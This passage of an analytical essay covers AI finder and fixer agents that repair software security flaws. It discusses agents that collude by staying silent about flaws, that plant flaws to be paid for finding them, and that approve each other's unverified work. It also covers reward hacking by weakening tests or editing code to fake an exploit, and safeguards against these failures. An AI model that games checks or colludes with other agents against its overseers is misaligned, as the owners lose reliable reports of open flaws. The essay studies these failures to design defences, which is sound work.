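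These studies tested models on legal questions, forecasts, general knowledge and short programs, so they don't show how often a finder and a fixer overlook the same security flaw. Their errors are probably less correlated when one of them is a fuzzer, because a fuzzer detects crashes without relying on a model's judgement.

### Scores that reward silence

A finder can also learn to stay quiet about flaws it has noticed. Suppose it earns 1 point for each finding that the fixer confirms and loses 4 for each one the fixer rejects. If it expects the fixer to confirm a finding with probability $c$, reporting pays when

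$$c - 4(1-c) > 0$$

so the finder should report only when $c$ is above 0.8. If it is 90% sure of a flaw and the fixer always judges correctly, reporting earns 0.5 points on average. Now suppose the fixer wrongly rejects a quarter of real flaws, perhaps because they are hard to reproduce. The chance of confirmation falls to 67.5%, reporting loses about 0.6 points on average, and the finder stays silent. Neither agent has made a deal with the other, but the difficult flaws disappear from the reports. The finalists in DARPA's competition had little reason for such silence, because the penalty for inaccuracy was so small.

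The incentive is stronger when one model does both jobs. Developers sometimes train a single model to write programs and the tests that check them. Suppose the model earns 10 points when its program passes its tests and loses 3 when the tests are weak. It then earns 7 points for a trivial test and nothing for a demanding test that exposes a mistake. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-collusion" and gives it as the reason for separating the two jobs. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) calls a similar failure "permissiveness collapse".

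Wang and colleagues train one model to write programs and another to write tests. The testing model is rewarded when a program fails, so trivial tests bring it little reward. The system also reruns tests that earlier programs failed, so the coding model can't gain by repeating an old mistake. The resulting coding model matched or beat models trained on human-written tests.

Nunez and Najafirad keep a single model but reward a test only if it helps separate correct programs from incorrect ones. This raised the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt by 5.8 percentage points for a smaller model and 7.1 for a larger one.

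Both methods need a reliable way to tell during training whether a program or test is correct, such as a known correct solution. A company repairing its own software usually has no such solution. Using two separate agents is also not enough if the company scores them on the same target. If both score better when there are fewer open findings, the finder can improve its score by not reporting bugs, just as the fixer can by repairing them.

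### How much should an owner pay for a report?

The economist Jean Tirole studied a related problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner relies on a supervisor to report on a worker, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide bad news. The finder corresponds to the supervisor and the fixer to the worker.

Suppose the fixer loses 100 points if the finder reports a flaw in its patch. Software agents usually have no cash to offer, but the fixer could reward the finder's silence by confirming its doubtful reports without checking them. Favours transfer value inefficiently, so assume the finder gains only 0.6 points for each point the fixer gives up. The fixer would give up at most 100 points to keep the flaw hidden, which would be worth 60 to the finder. The owner therefore has to offer at least 60 points for the report.

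If the owner rewards the finder with only 50 points for reporting a finding, the fixer can give up 90 points, worth 54 to the finder, in exchange for silence. The finder then gains 4 points by staying silent, and the fixer loses 10 fewer points than if the finding were reported. If the reward is 60 points, no deal leaves both of them better off.

More generally, if the fixer's stake is $S$ and the finder receives a fraction $k$ of whatever the fixer gives up, the reward $w$ must satisfy

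$$w \geq kS$$

The owner can meet this condition by raising the reward or by making favours harder to exchange. If an independent check of the doubtful reports cuts $k$ to 0.2, a reward of 20 is enough. A high reward may also add up to less than it seems, because the owner gives it only when there is something to report. If 5% of patches have a flaw, a reward of 60 averages 3 points per patch.

### Creating flaws to be paid for finding them

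A high enough reward for findings creates an incentive to add flaws instead of suppressing findings. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Officials later saw live rats without tails in the streets and discovered that people were breeding rats for the bounty. Similarly, a fixer could write flaws into its patches for the finder to report.

In the example above, this pays if the finder's reward can compensate the fixer for its lost 100 points. At a reward of 200, the finder could return favours that cost it 180 points. They would be worth 108 to the fixer, so the fixer would gain 8 points and the finder 20. At a reward of 60, the most the finder could offer would be worth 36 to the fixer, which is far too little. Ignoring the effort of planting a flaw, the pair has no profitable deal of either kind when

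$$kS \leq w \leq \frac{S}{k}$$

With these numbers, the reward should be between 60 and about 167. The range narrows as favours become easier to exchange. If $k$ is 1, only a reward of exactly 100 removes both temptations.

The upper limit depends on the owner being able to trace the flaw to the fixer. If the owner can't, the fixer loses nothing by planting it, and any reward for the finder can make the scheme worthwhile. If the fixer also earns points for each repair, it gains twice from the same flaw. Companies that pay outsiders for finding flaws often exclude their own employees, partly to prevent such schemes. They might also hesitate to pay per finding when one vendor supplies both the finder and the fixer.

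An agent doesn't have to plan any of this. If a company rewards a fixer in training for the number of repairs it completes, training could favour patches that soon need another repair. The risk remains theoretical, because none of the research cited here reports AI agents creating flaws to be paid for finding them.

### When is a silent deal worth keeping?

A finder and a fixer that exchange favours would probably do so over many cycles, so each has to weigh what it could gain now by breaking the deal against what it would lose later. Suppose the finder earns 3 points per cycle while it stays quiet about the fixer's mistakes and the fixer approves its doubtful reports. If the finder instead reports everything, it earns 5 points in that cycle. The fixer then retaliates by rejecting the finder's doubtful reports, and the finder earns 1 point in every later cycle.

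Call these payoffs $g = 3$, $d = 5$ and $p = 1$, and let $\delta$ be how much a point in the next cycle counts compared with a point now. Keeping the deal is worth $g + \delta g + \delta^2 g + \dots$, which adds up to $g/(1-\delta)$. Breaking it is worth $d$ now and $p$ in each later cycle. The finder therefore keeps the deal when

$$\frac{g}{1-\delta} \geq d + \frac{\delta p}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ gives $g \geq d - \delta(d-p)$, and so

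$$\delta \geq \frac{d-g}{d-p}$$

With these payoffs, the limit is $(5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$. The finder breaks the deal if points in the next cycle count for less than half as much as points now. $\delta$ includes the chance that the pair will still be working together. If the owner replaces one of them with probability 0.6 after each cycle, $\delta$ can be at most 0.4, so the deal fails. The fixer must meet the same kind of condition with its own payoffs.

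| Change to the example | $g$ | $d$ | $p$ | Smallest $\delta$ that sustains the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The owner pays more for reports | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The fixer can retaliate less | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |

If the fixer needs $n$ cycles to notice that the finder has broken the deal, the finder earns 5 points in each of those cycles, and the condition becomes $\delta^n \geq 0.5$. This means $\delta$ has to be at least 0.71 for two cycles and 0.87 for five. The slow feedback that makes a repair loop overshoot would therefore also make this kind of collusion harder to sustain.

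### What pricing programs have learned

Most of the evidence that programs can learn such deals comes from pricing experiments. In the best-known one, published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, with no means of communicating and no instruction to cooperate. The programs learned to charge more than competing sellers would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This resembles the retaliation in the example above, although nobody had programmed it.

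The main criticism is that the learning took too long to matter in practice. In the researchers' main example, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average, which would take 97 years at one repair cycle per hour. The critics Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the programs worked and concluded that there was no immediate reason for alarm.

A seller could save time by training programs in a simulation first, but the programs might then fail to cooperate with a real competitor. Research summarised in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that this kind of collusion tends to break down when a program meets a rival it did not train with.

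The objection about time is weaker for language models, because they have already been trained when they begin interacting. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that innocuous phrases in their instructions changed how far the prices rose. An owner could therefore encourage collusion by accident through the wording of a prompt.

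Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that a written instruction against collusion was unreliable in a simulated market, while an enforced rule worked. They also describe research on shopping platforms and sellers that independently learn strategies that suit each other and exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so customers lose out without any agreement between the platform and the sellers. This is closer to the case of finders and fixers than two rival shops would be, because a platform and a seller also have different jobs.

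Prices are still much easier to coordinate than silence about flaws. Each seller can see the other's price after every round and respond. If a finder reports nothing about a patch, the fixer can't easily tell whether the finder is withholding a flaw or found none.

### The closest experiment so far

None of the research cited here documents a finder and a fixer colluding to hide security flaws, in live use or in an experiment. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few companies run both agents without supervision and successful suppression would be hard to notice.

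Cahyono's experiment comes closest. Two language-model agents each examine a Python function, decide whether it has a bug, and then accept or reject the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log. But each log is at least 2,000 characters long, and the agents can send only 200 characters at a time over two rounds, so an agent that follows the rules must reject. The agents earn 10 points for each verdict that correctly reflects whether the other did its task properly, so accepting usually earns more points.

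Shi, Zhang and Yang, who designed the game, found that agents came to accept each other's unverified work in 94% of trials across ten models. To study what happens afterwards, Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where both agents had accepted twice, then restarted each history with one thing changed. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents still accepted.

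| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents that had never received a reward never both accepted, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour but not to continue it. The repeated game doesn't predict that agents will keep accepting once the points stop, because they then have nothing to gain from a deal. One DeepSeek agent noted in its private reasoning that the reward was "no longer paid" and that it should follow the rules, then accepted anyway. The agents seem to keep accepting more from habit, kept up by memory, than from calculating what they would gain.

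Replacing one agent in a pair did not fully stop the acceptance of unverified work. After the reward stopped, the new agent always rejected such work, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent went back to accepting each other's work in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for pairs of new agents. A new agent built on a different model often began accepting its partner's work too.

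It is debatable whether this counts as collusion. The rule was impossible to satisfy, and an agent whose goal was to give correct verdicts had good reason to rely on a summary. Cahyono also ran a test in which the agents could send complete logs and one agent's work contained planted faults. Agents that had been accepting unverified work for several rounds then accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they had not learned to hide faults they could see. But Cahyono planted no faults while the logs were too long to send, so the experiment doesn't show how many the agents would have accepted then.

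The sample is also biased towards persistence, because Cahyono kept only pairs that had started accepting each other's work within ten rounds. And the two agents had identical jobs, unlike a finder and a fixer. The result is still relevant to a repair pipeline with a check that nobody can carry out properly, such as a requirement to read every log before a deadline that is too short to allow it. Agents that learn to approve patches without the evidence may keep doing so after the owner changes their scores. Wiping their memories would probably stop them, but would also erase their record of which repairs had failed.

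## What keeps the loop stable, and what does it cost?

Most safeguards for finders and fixers also delay or block some repairs that would have worked. Some safeguards prevent one failure but make another more likely.

### Thresholds, waiting periods and limits

*Hysteresis* means using one threshold for taking an action and a different one for reversing it. Suppose a service has a strict upload filter that stops attacks but also blocks some legitimate files. A monitor measures the share of incoming files that contain errors, which the choice of filter doesn't affect. With a single threshold, the monitor turns the strict filter on when the share is above 5% and off when it is below. With hysteresis, it turns the filter on above 5% but leaves it on until the share falls below 2%.

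| Minute | Errors | Filter with one threshold (5%) | Filter with two thresholds (5% and 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | Off | Off |
| 10 | 5.2% | On | On |
| 20 | 4.9% | Off | On |
| 30 | 5.1% | On | On |
| 40 | 4.7% | Off | On |
| 50 | 5.3% | On | On |
| 60 | 3.5% | Off | On |
| 70 | 1.8% | Off | Off |

The second threshold cuts the number of switches from six to two. But the strict filter now runs for 60 minutes instead of 30, so it blocks more legitimate files. If errors had settled at 3%, the filter would have stayed on indefinitely.

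Hysteresis doesn't help when the action itself pushes the measurement past both thresholds. Suppose a faulty patch raises errors from 1% to 6%. The monitor removes the patch, errors fall back to 1%, and the monitor deploys it again. A retry limit would stop this cycle. For example, the monitor could call a person after the second removal.

Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, ignores small changes in a similar way. It adds copies of a program when the existing ones are busy and removes copies when they are idle. If 50 copies use 90% of their processors and the target is 75%, it raises the number to 60. By default it does nothing unless the load is more than 10% away from the target. This 10% tolerance was too coarse for large deployments, so operators can now set separate tolerances for adding and removing copies (Kubernetes, 2025). They typically add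 copies quickly and remove them slowly. An owner could treat security patches the same way, making them easier to deploy than to remove.

A rate limit, such as AWS's limit on removing capacity, caps how much an agent can change in a given time. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, a design proposal, gives the example of adding at most one copy every 300 seconds. This prevents a sudden overreaction, but growing from one copy to ten would take 45 minutes, even in a real emergency.

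Waiting periods stop a fixer from correcting the same error twice. In the earlier example of a filter with a delay of one cycle, a gain of 1.2 produced growing swings because the fixer kept acting on old results. If the fixer waits for the results of each correction before making the next, the same gain takes the error from 10 kilobytes to −2 and then to 0.4, so the loop settles. The drawback is that the fixer may take an extra cycle to respond to a new error, which matters if attackers are already exploiting it.

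Route flap damping, the rule that makes internet routers ignore unstable routes, combines waiting with hysteresis. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) lists the usual settings. On a Cisco router, each disappearance of a route adds 1,000 penalty points, and the total halves every 15 minutes. The router ignores the route once the total exceeds 2,000 points and uses it again when the total falls to 750. Three disappearances in quick succession would make the router ignore a route for about 30 minutes.

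In figures from RIPE, a forum for European network operators, damping with a threshold of 2,000 cut routing updates by 47% but suppressed 14% of address blocks at some point in the experiment. With a threshold of 6,000, it cut updates by 19% and suppressed 2.1% of blocks. By then many operators had turned damping off, according to Pelsser and colleagues, because it severely penalised well-connected sites. An owner who sets a waiting period for a fixer should probably measure both the benefit and the harm instead of trusting the default.

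A retry limit ends a loop that will never settle, but it can also end one that is still making progress. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) had an agent check a large code change against a written specification until two checks in a row found nothing. This took 17 checks and led to 116 corrections. The fifth check led to only two corrections, but later ones led to another 62. With a limit of ten checks, the loop would have ended before 25 of the corrections were made.

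### Version checks

Slowing agents down doesn't resolve a conflict between their goals. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that is meant to delete a virtual machine permanently and another that is meant to replace it with a fresh copy. If the replacing agent acts first, the deleting agent finds no machine and keeps retrying until the new copy appears, then deletes it. If the deleting agent acts first, the replacing agent recreates the machine. The result depends on timing, and neither agent has information about the other's goal.

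The simplest remedy is to give each file or machine one owner, the only agent allowed to change it. But *CoAgent* (2026) points out that this requires knowing in advance what each agent will change, which is often impossible because agents form their plans as they work. Running one agent at a time avoids the problem but is slow. In a small test by Li and colleagues, six requests to Microsoft's cloud took 33.03 seconds when sent one at a time. Sending them as soon as they were ready took 18.33 seconds, but the cloud rejected one. A coordinator that delayed only conflicting requests completed all six in 25.55 seconds.

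An agent that has lost ownership may also keep working because it was never notified. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes such a worker, which behaves correctly given the information it has. Only a check at the place where it writes can stop its outdated change.

A *version check* does this by comparing version numbers at the moment of writing:

1. Fixer A reads a file at version 17 and begins a patch.
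2. Fixer B repairs the same flaw, and the file becomes version 18.
3. Fixer A submits its patch, marked as based on version 17.
4. The storage system compares 17 with 18, rejects the patch and returns the current file.
5. Fixer A runs the proof of vulnerability on version 18. It no longer causes a crash, so Fixer A drops its patch.

The check and the write must be a single step, or another agent can change the file between them. AWS's slow DNS program left this gap by checking its plan only at the start. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested different checks on a database with 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting access. When they timed a change to fall between the check and the write, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe change, the same share as with no check. When the check and the write were one step, none of 3,520 attempts ended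 in an unsafe change.

However, the version check also blocked 80% of the changes that would have been safe despite someone else's change. In a code repository, for example, it could reject a patch because another agent had corrected a comment in the same file. Zheng and colleagues also tried checking only the conditions that made the change safe, such as whether the agent still had permission. This blocked none of the harmless cases and raised the share of attempts that finished safely from 38.1% to 74.4%, but it missed all five hazards outside the listed conditions. A version check is therefore the better choice when nobody can list everything a repair depends on.

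The version number should come from the software's record. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it was given in 43.7% of its proposals. When the check relied on the model's number, 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe changes.

Version checks can also cause oscillation if two agents keep invalidating each other's edits. STORM, a system described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), briefly reserves the file for an agent whose edit it has just rejected. On a coding benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a team using STORM passed 82.5% of tests in the average project, compared with 63.8% for a team working on separate copies and 66.4% for a single agent. With two other models, the single agent scored higher than STORM, and it always cost less per point.

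Some safeguards against conflicting edits can also discard findings. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports tests in which one agent edited while another reviewed. Both locking and a check before saving discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session, after the model had already done the work. A repair pipeline should therefore save a finding even when it rejects the edit that came with it.

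### The rule in STRATUS

Agents also need a way back when a repair fails. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of AI agents that repairs cloud systems without human help. STRATUS calculates how badly the system is doing from the number of alerts $A$, broken service guarantees $V$ and unhealthy machines $L$:

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ determine how much each problem counts. Before a repair, STRATUS saves the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates $\mu$ again. If $\mu$ is no higher than before, it keeps the repair. Otherwise, a separate agent restores the saved state.

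The score can rise temporarily during a repair. In one example, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a bad update raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change, which returns the score to 15.

The rule requires that only one agent can change the system at a time and that undoing a repair restores the saved state exactly. STRATUS therefore refuses commands it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

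With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 test problems. A version that tried only once solved 2, and one that retried without undoing its failed repairs solved 3. Leaving failed repairs in place evidently made the next attempt harder. The full system averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem, compared with 73 seconds and $0.16 for the version that tried once.

These tests are small, and some were unrealistically easy. STRATUS solved eight problems from a second benchmark by restarting the failed parts, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared on restart. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

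The score is the main weakness for security patches because it counts alerts but not open flaws. Suppose a faulty patch causes three alerts worth one point each. Rolling it back lowers the score from 3 to 0, so STRATUS would keep the rollback even though it had reopened a known flaw. An owner could add five points for every open flaw with a proof of vulnerability. The rollback would then raise the score from 3 to 5, and STRATUS would restore the patch. But someone would have to decide how many failed uploads are as bad as one open flaw.

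The rule also allows changes that leave the score the same, so it doesn't prevent oscillation between two equally bad states. STRATUS relies on a limit of nine retries to stop such oscillation.

### Tests and reviewers that the fixer can't control

A fixer that can edit its tests may pass by weakening them, and finders can take similar shortcuts. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, uses AI agents to search its own code for flaws. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) warns that an agent will edit the source code to make its attack work, then report the flaw it created. Cloudflare therefore runs every proof against the original code. A repair must also turn a failing test into a passing one to pass automatically.

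At Cloudflare, an agent that can't submit findings of its own tries to disprove each finding. Findings that survive go to a second system, which uses a different model. Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 survived the first stage. After Cloudflare added findings from another tool and removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, 7,245 remained for engineers. These numbers measure how much work the checks save, but not how many real flaws they wrongly reject.

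A finder may also report nothing because it has failed. Cloudflare found that an error from a model provider can arrive as ordinary text, so a failed search can look like one that found no flaws. Its system now repeats any search that reports nothing. This means paying to search some clean code twice, but it stops errors from being mistaken for clean results.

A separate reviewer helps only if it is willing to disagree. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one agent reviewed code and another criticised the review. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, then gave in when the reviewer confidently disagreed without citing any code. Over 100 code changes, the pair scored 0.457 for how well their comments matched those of human reviewers, while a single reviewer scored 0.495. When Qiu and Gill required the agents to support disagreements with evidence, the pair's score rose to 0.533.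 They designed the new instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

An owner can also protect safety checks in the program itself. Chen and colleagues built a list of checks that the model could not remove by looking for functions with names such as "validate" or "sanitize". To find checks with less obvious names, they also traced how user input reached risky operations, such as database commands.

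Fuzzing the patched program can reveal a crash that the original proof would miss. How long to run it depends on how rare the crash is. If a fuzzer triggers a remaining flaw once every ten minutes on average, the chance of finding it in $t$ minutes is

$$1-e^{-t/10}$$

which is 39% after five minutes and 95% after thirty. Testing 80 patches one after another would take under seven hours at five minutes each and 40 hours at thirty.

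### Planting flaws to count the missed ones

To measure how much a finder misses, an owner can plant known flaws in a copy of the program. If the owner plants 20 and the finder reports 15 of them, the estimated miss rate is $5/20$, or 25%. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones.

Suppose the finder also reports 60 real flaws. If it finds 75% of the real flaws in the program, there are about $60/0.75 = 80$ in total, and about 20 remain unreported. This estimate is rough. With only 20 planted flaws, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 49%, so between 6 and 58 real flaws could remain unreported.

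Repeating the test shows whether a shorter list of findings means the code has fewer flaws. Suppose the finder reports 30 real flaws the following month. If it still finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, the estimated total has fallen from 80 to 40. If it finds only 8, the estimate is $30/0.4 = 75$, so the code has barely improved and the finder has become worse at reporting flaws.

Planted flaws are often simpler than real ones, so a test that uses them would overstate the finder's ability. This is a serious risk because Cloudflare found that a single search catches only about half of the bugs that repeated searches do, and mostly the simpler ones. If the same model plants and searches, it may also miss real flaws of a kind it would not plant. Restoring old flaws that people originally missed is more realistic, though a model may have learned them from its training data. Gushchin's test of the Linux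 reviewer Sashiko used real bugs of this kind. Whoever plants the flaws must keep the altered copy away from live systems and hide the list of flaws from the finder.

### What a proof leaves open

A machine-checked proof can cover all the inputs in a stated range, while a test checks only a limited number. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof. Until recently, writing such proofs was too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

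AI has made such proofs much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. One set of proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they do only one thing at a time.

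A proof like this is a strong oracle for a fixer. If every patch must come with a new proof of the same property, the regression rate for that property is zero within the proof's limits, however many times the fixer revises the code.

The proof covers only the property someone wrote down. A program with no memory errors can still have other security flaws. A badly chosen property can even reward a bad repair. If the property is that the parser never accepts a malformed file, a parser that rejects every file satisfies it, and the proof checker will correctly accept the proof. The owner also needs to require that the parser accepts every valid file.

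A fixer that can edit the property could weaken it, as Lee's repair agent weakened its tests. A person should therefore approve the property and any changes to it. This takes less time than reviewing every patch, because a property such as "never reads past the end of the file" can stay the same while the code changes.

### Should a person approve every repair?

A human reviewer can notice that a patch solves the wrong problem even when it passes every test. Cloudflare lets agents write and test repairs but requires a person to review each one before it merges, warning that a model may otherwise fix a security bug while breaking an unrelated feature. Leano (2026), in *Xint’s Auto-Remediation Approach*, also argues for human review, citing a study by Off-by-1 Labs in which 54% of complex AI patches had serious flaws. Xint, a security company, left out a button for submitting its patches to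 a project so that engineers have to copy the code themselves and are more likely to read it. Xint has an interest in this argument because it sells the approach.

Xint says its process often takes less than 30 minutes of human time per fix. At 30 minutes each, Cloudflare's 7,245 findings would take one person more than 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work. If new findings arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog will grow no matter how good the patches are.

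Review also adds delay. In Cloudflare's example, the agents find and repair 80 bugs in about 14 hours. The ten most urgent patches reach live systems in 5 days, and the rest take 15 to 20 days. Some of this time comes from releasing patches gradually, which would be sensible even without human review. But 5 days is a long time to leave a flaw open if attackers are already using it.

People who approve hundreds of good patches may also stop reading carefully. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 100 patches, five of which are bad. With about five minutes per patch, the reviewer catches only one of the bad ones. If automated checks handle the 80 patches with the lowest risk, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each of the other 20. If four of the bad patches are in that group and the reviewer catches three, two bad patches get through instead of four. This improvement depends on sorting the patches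 well. If the sorting is no better than chance, the 20 are likely to include only about one bad patch, so the reviewer will probably catch no more than before.

A gate must also be able to stop the change. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory one, where a reviewer can record a rejection but the change goes ahead anyway. An advisory gate takes as much reviewing time but protects much less.

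Abenhaïm's experiment is the strongest case here for removing human code review. The agent changed 189 files in three days for $2,430, and nobody inspected the code. Abenhaïm found no bugs in roughly thirty later sessions. Reviewing a change that large line by line would probably have been unrealistic. But this was one project, and Abenhaïm wrote both the software and the account of the experiment. A person also approved the goal and decided when to start each stage. The change added a feature instead of repairing a security flaw. A few weeks without visible bugs would be weaker evidence that a security patch worked, because attackers would be trying to get around it.

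Automatic deployment is easiest to justify for small, reversible patches, such as one that adds a missing check and leaves stored data unchanged. If such a patch passes tests that the fixer can't edit and goes to a few machines first, a mistake should do limited damage. Patches that change permissions, login rules or stored data should still need approval, since restoring the old code may not undo the harm. Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority one type of action at a time. An agent's success at adding missing checks is little reason to trust it with login rules.

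Since removing a security patch reopens the flaw, an owner could let agents deploy low-risk patches but require approval before they remove the same patch a second time. In the hourly rollback cycle described earlier, this rule would bring in a person after two hours instead of letting the cycle run all day. Patches that stayed in place would need no human time. The owner would still have to decide in advance which version runs until that person responds, the one that rejects valid uploads or the one with the known flaw.
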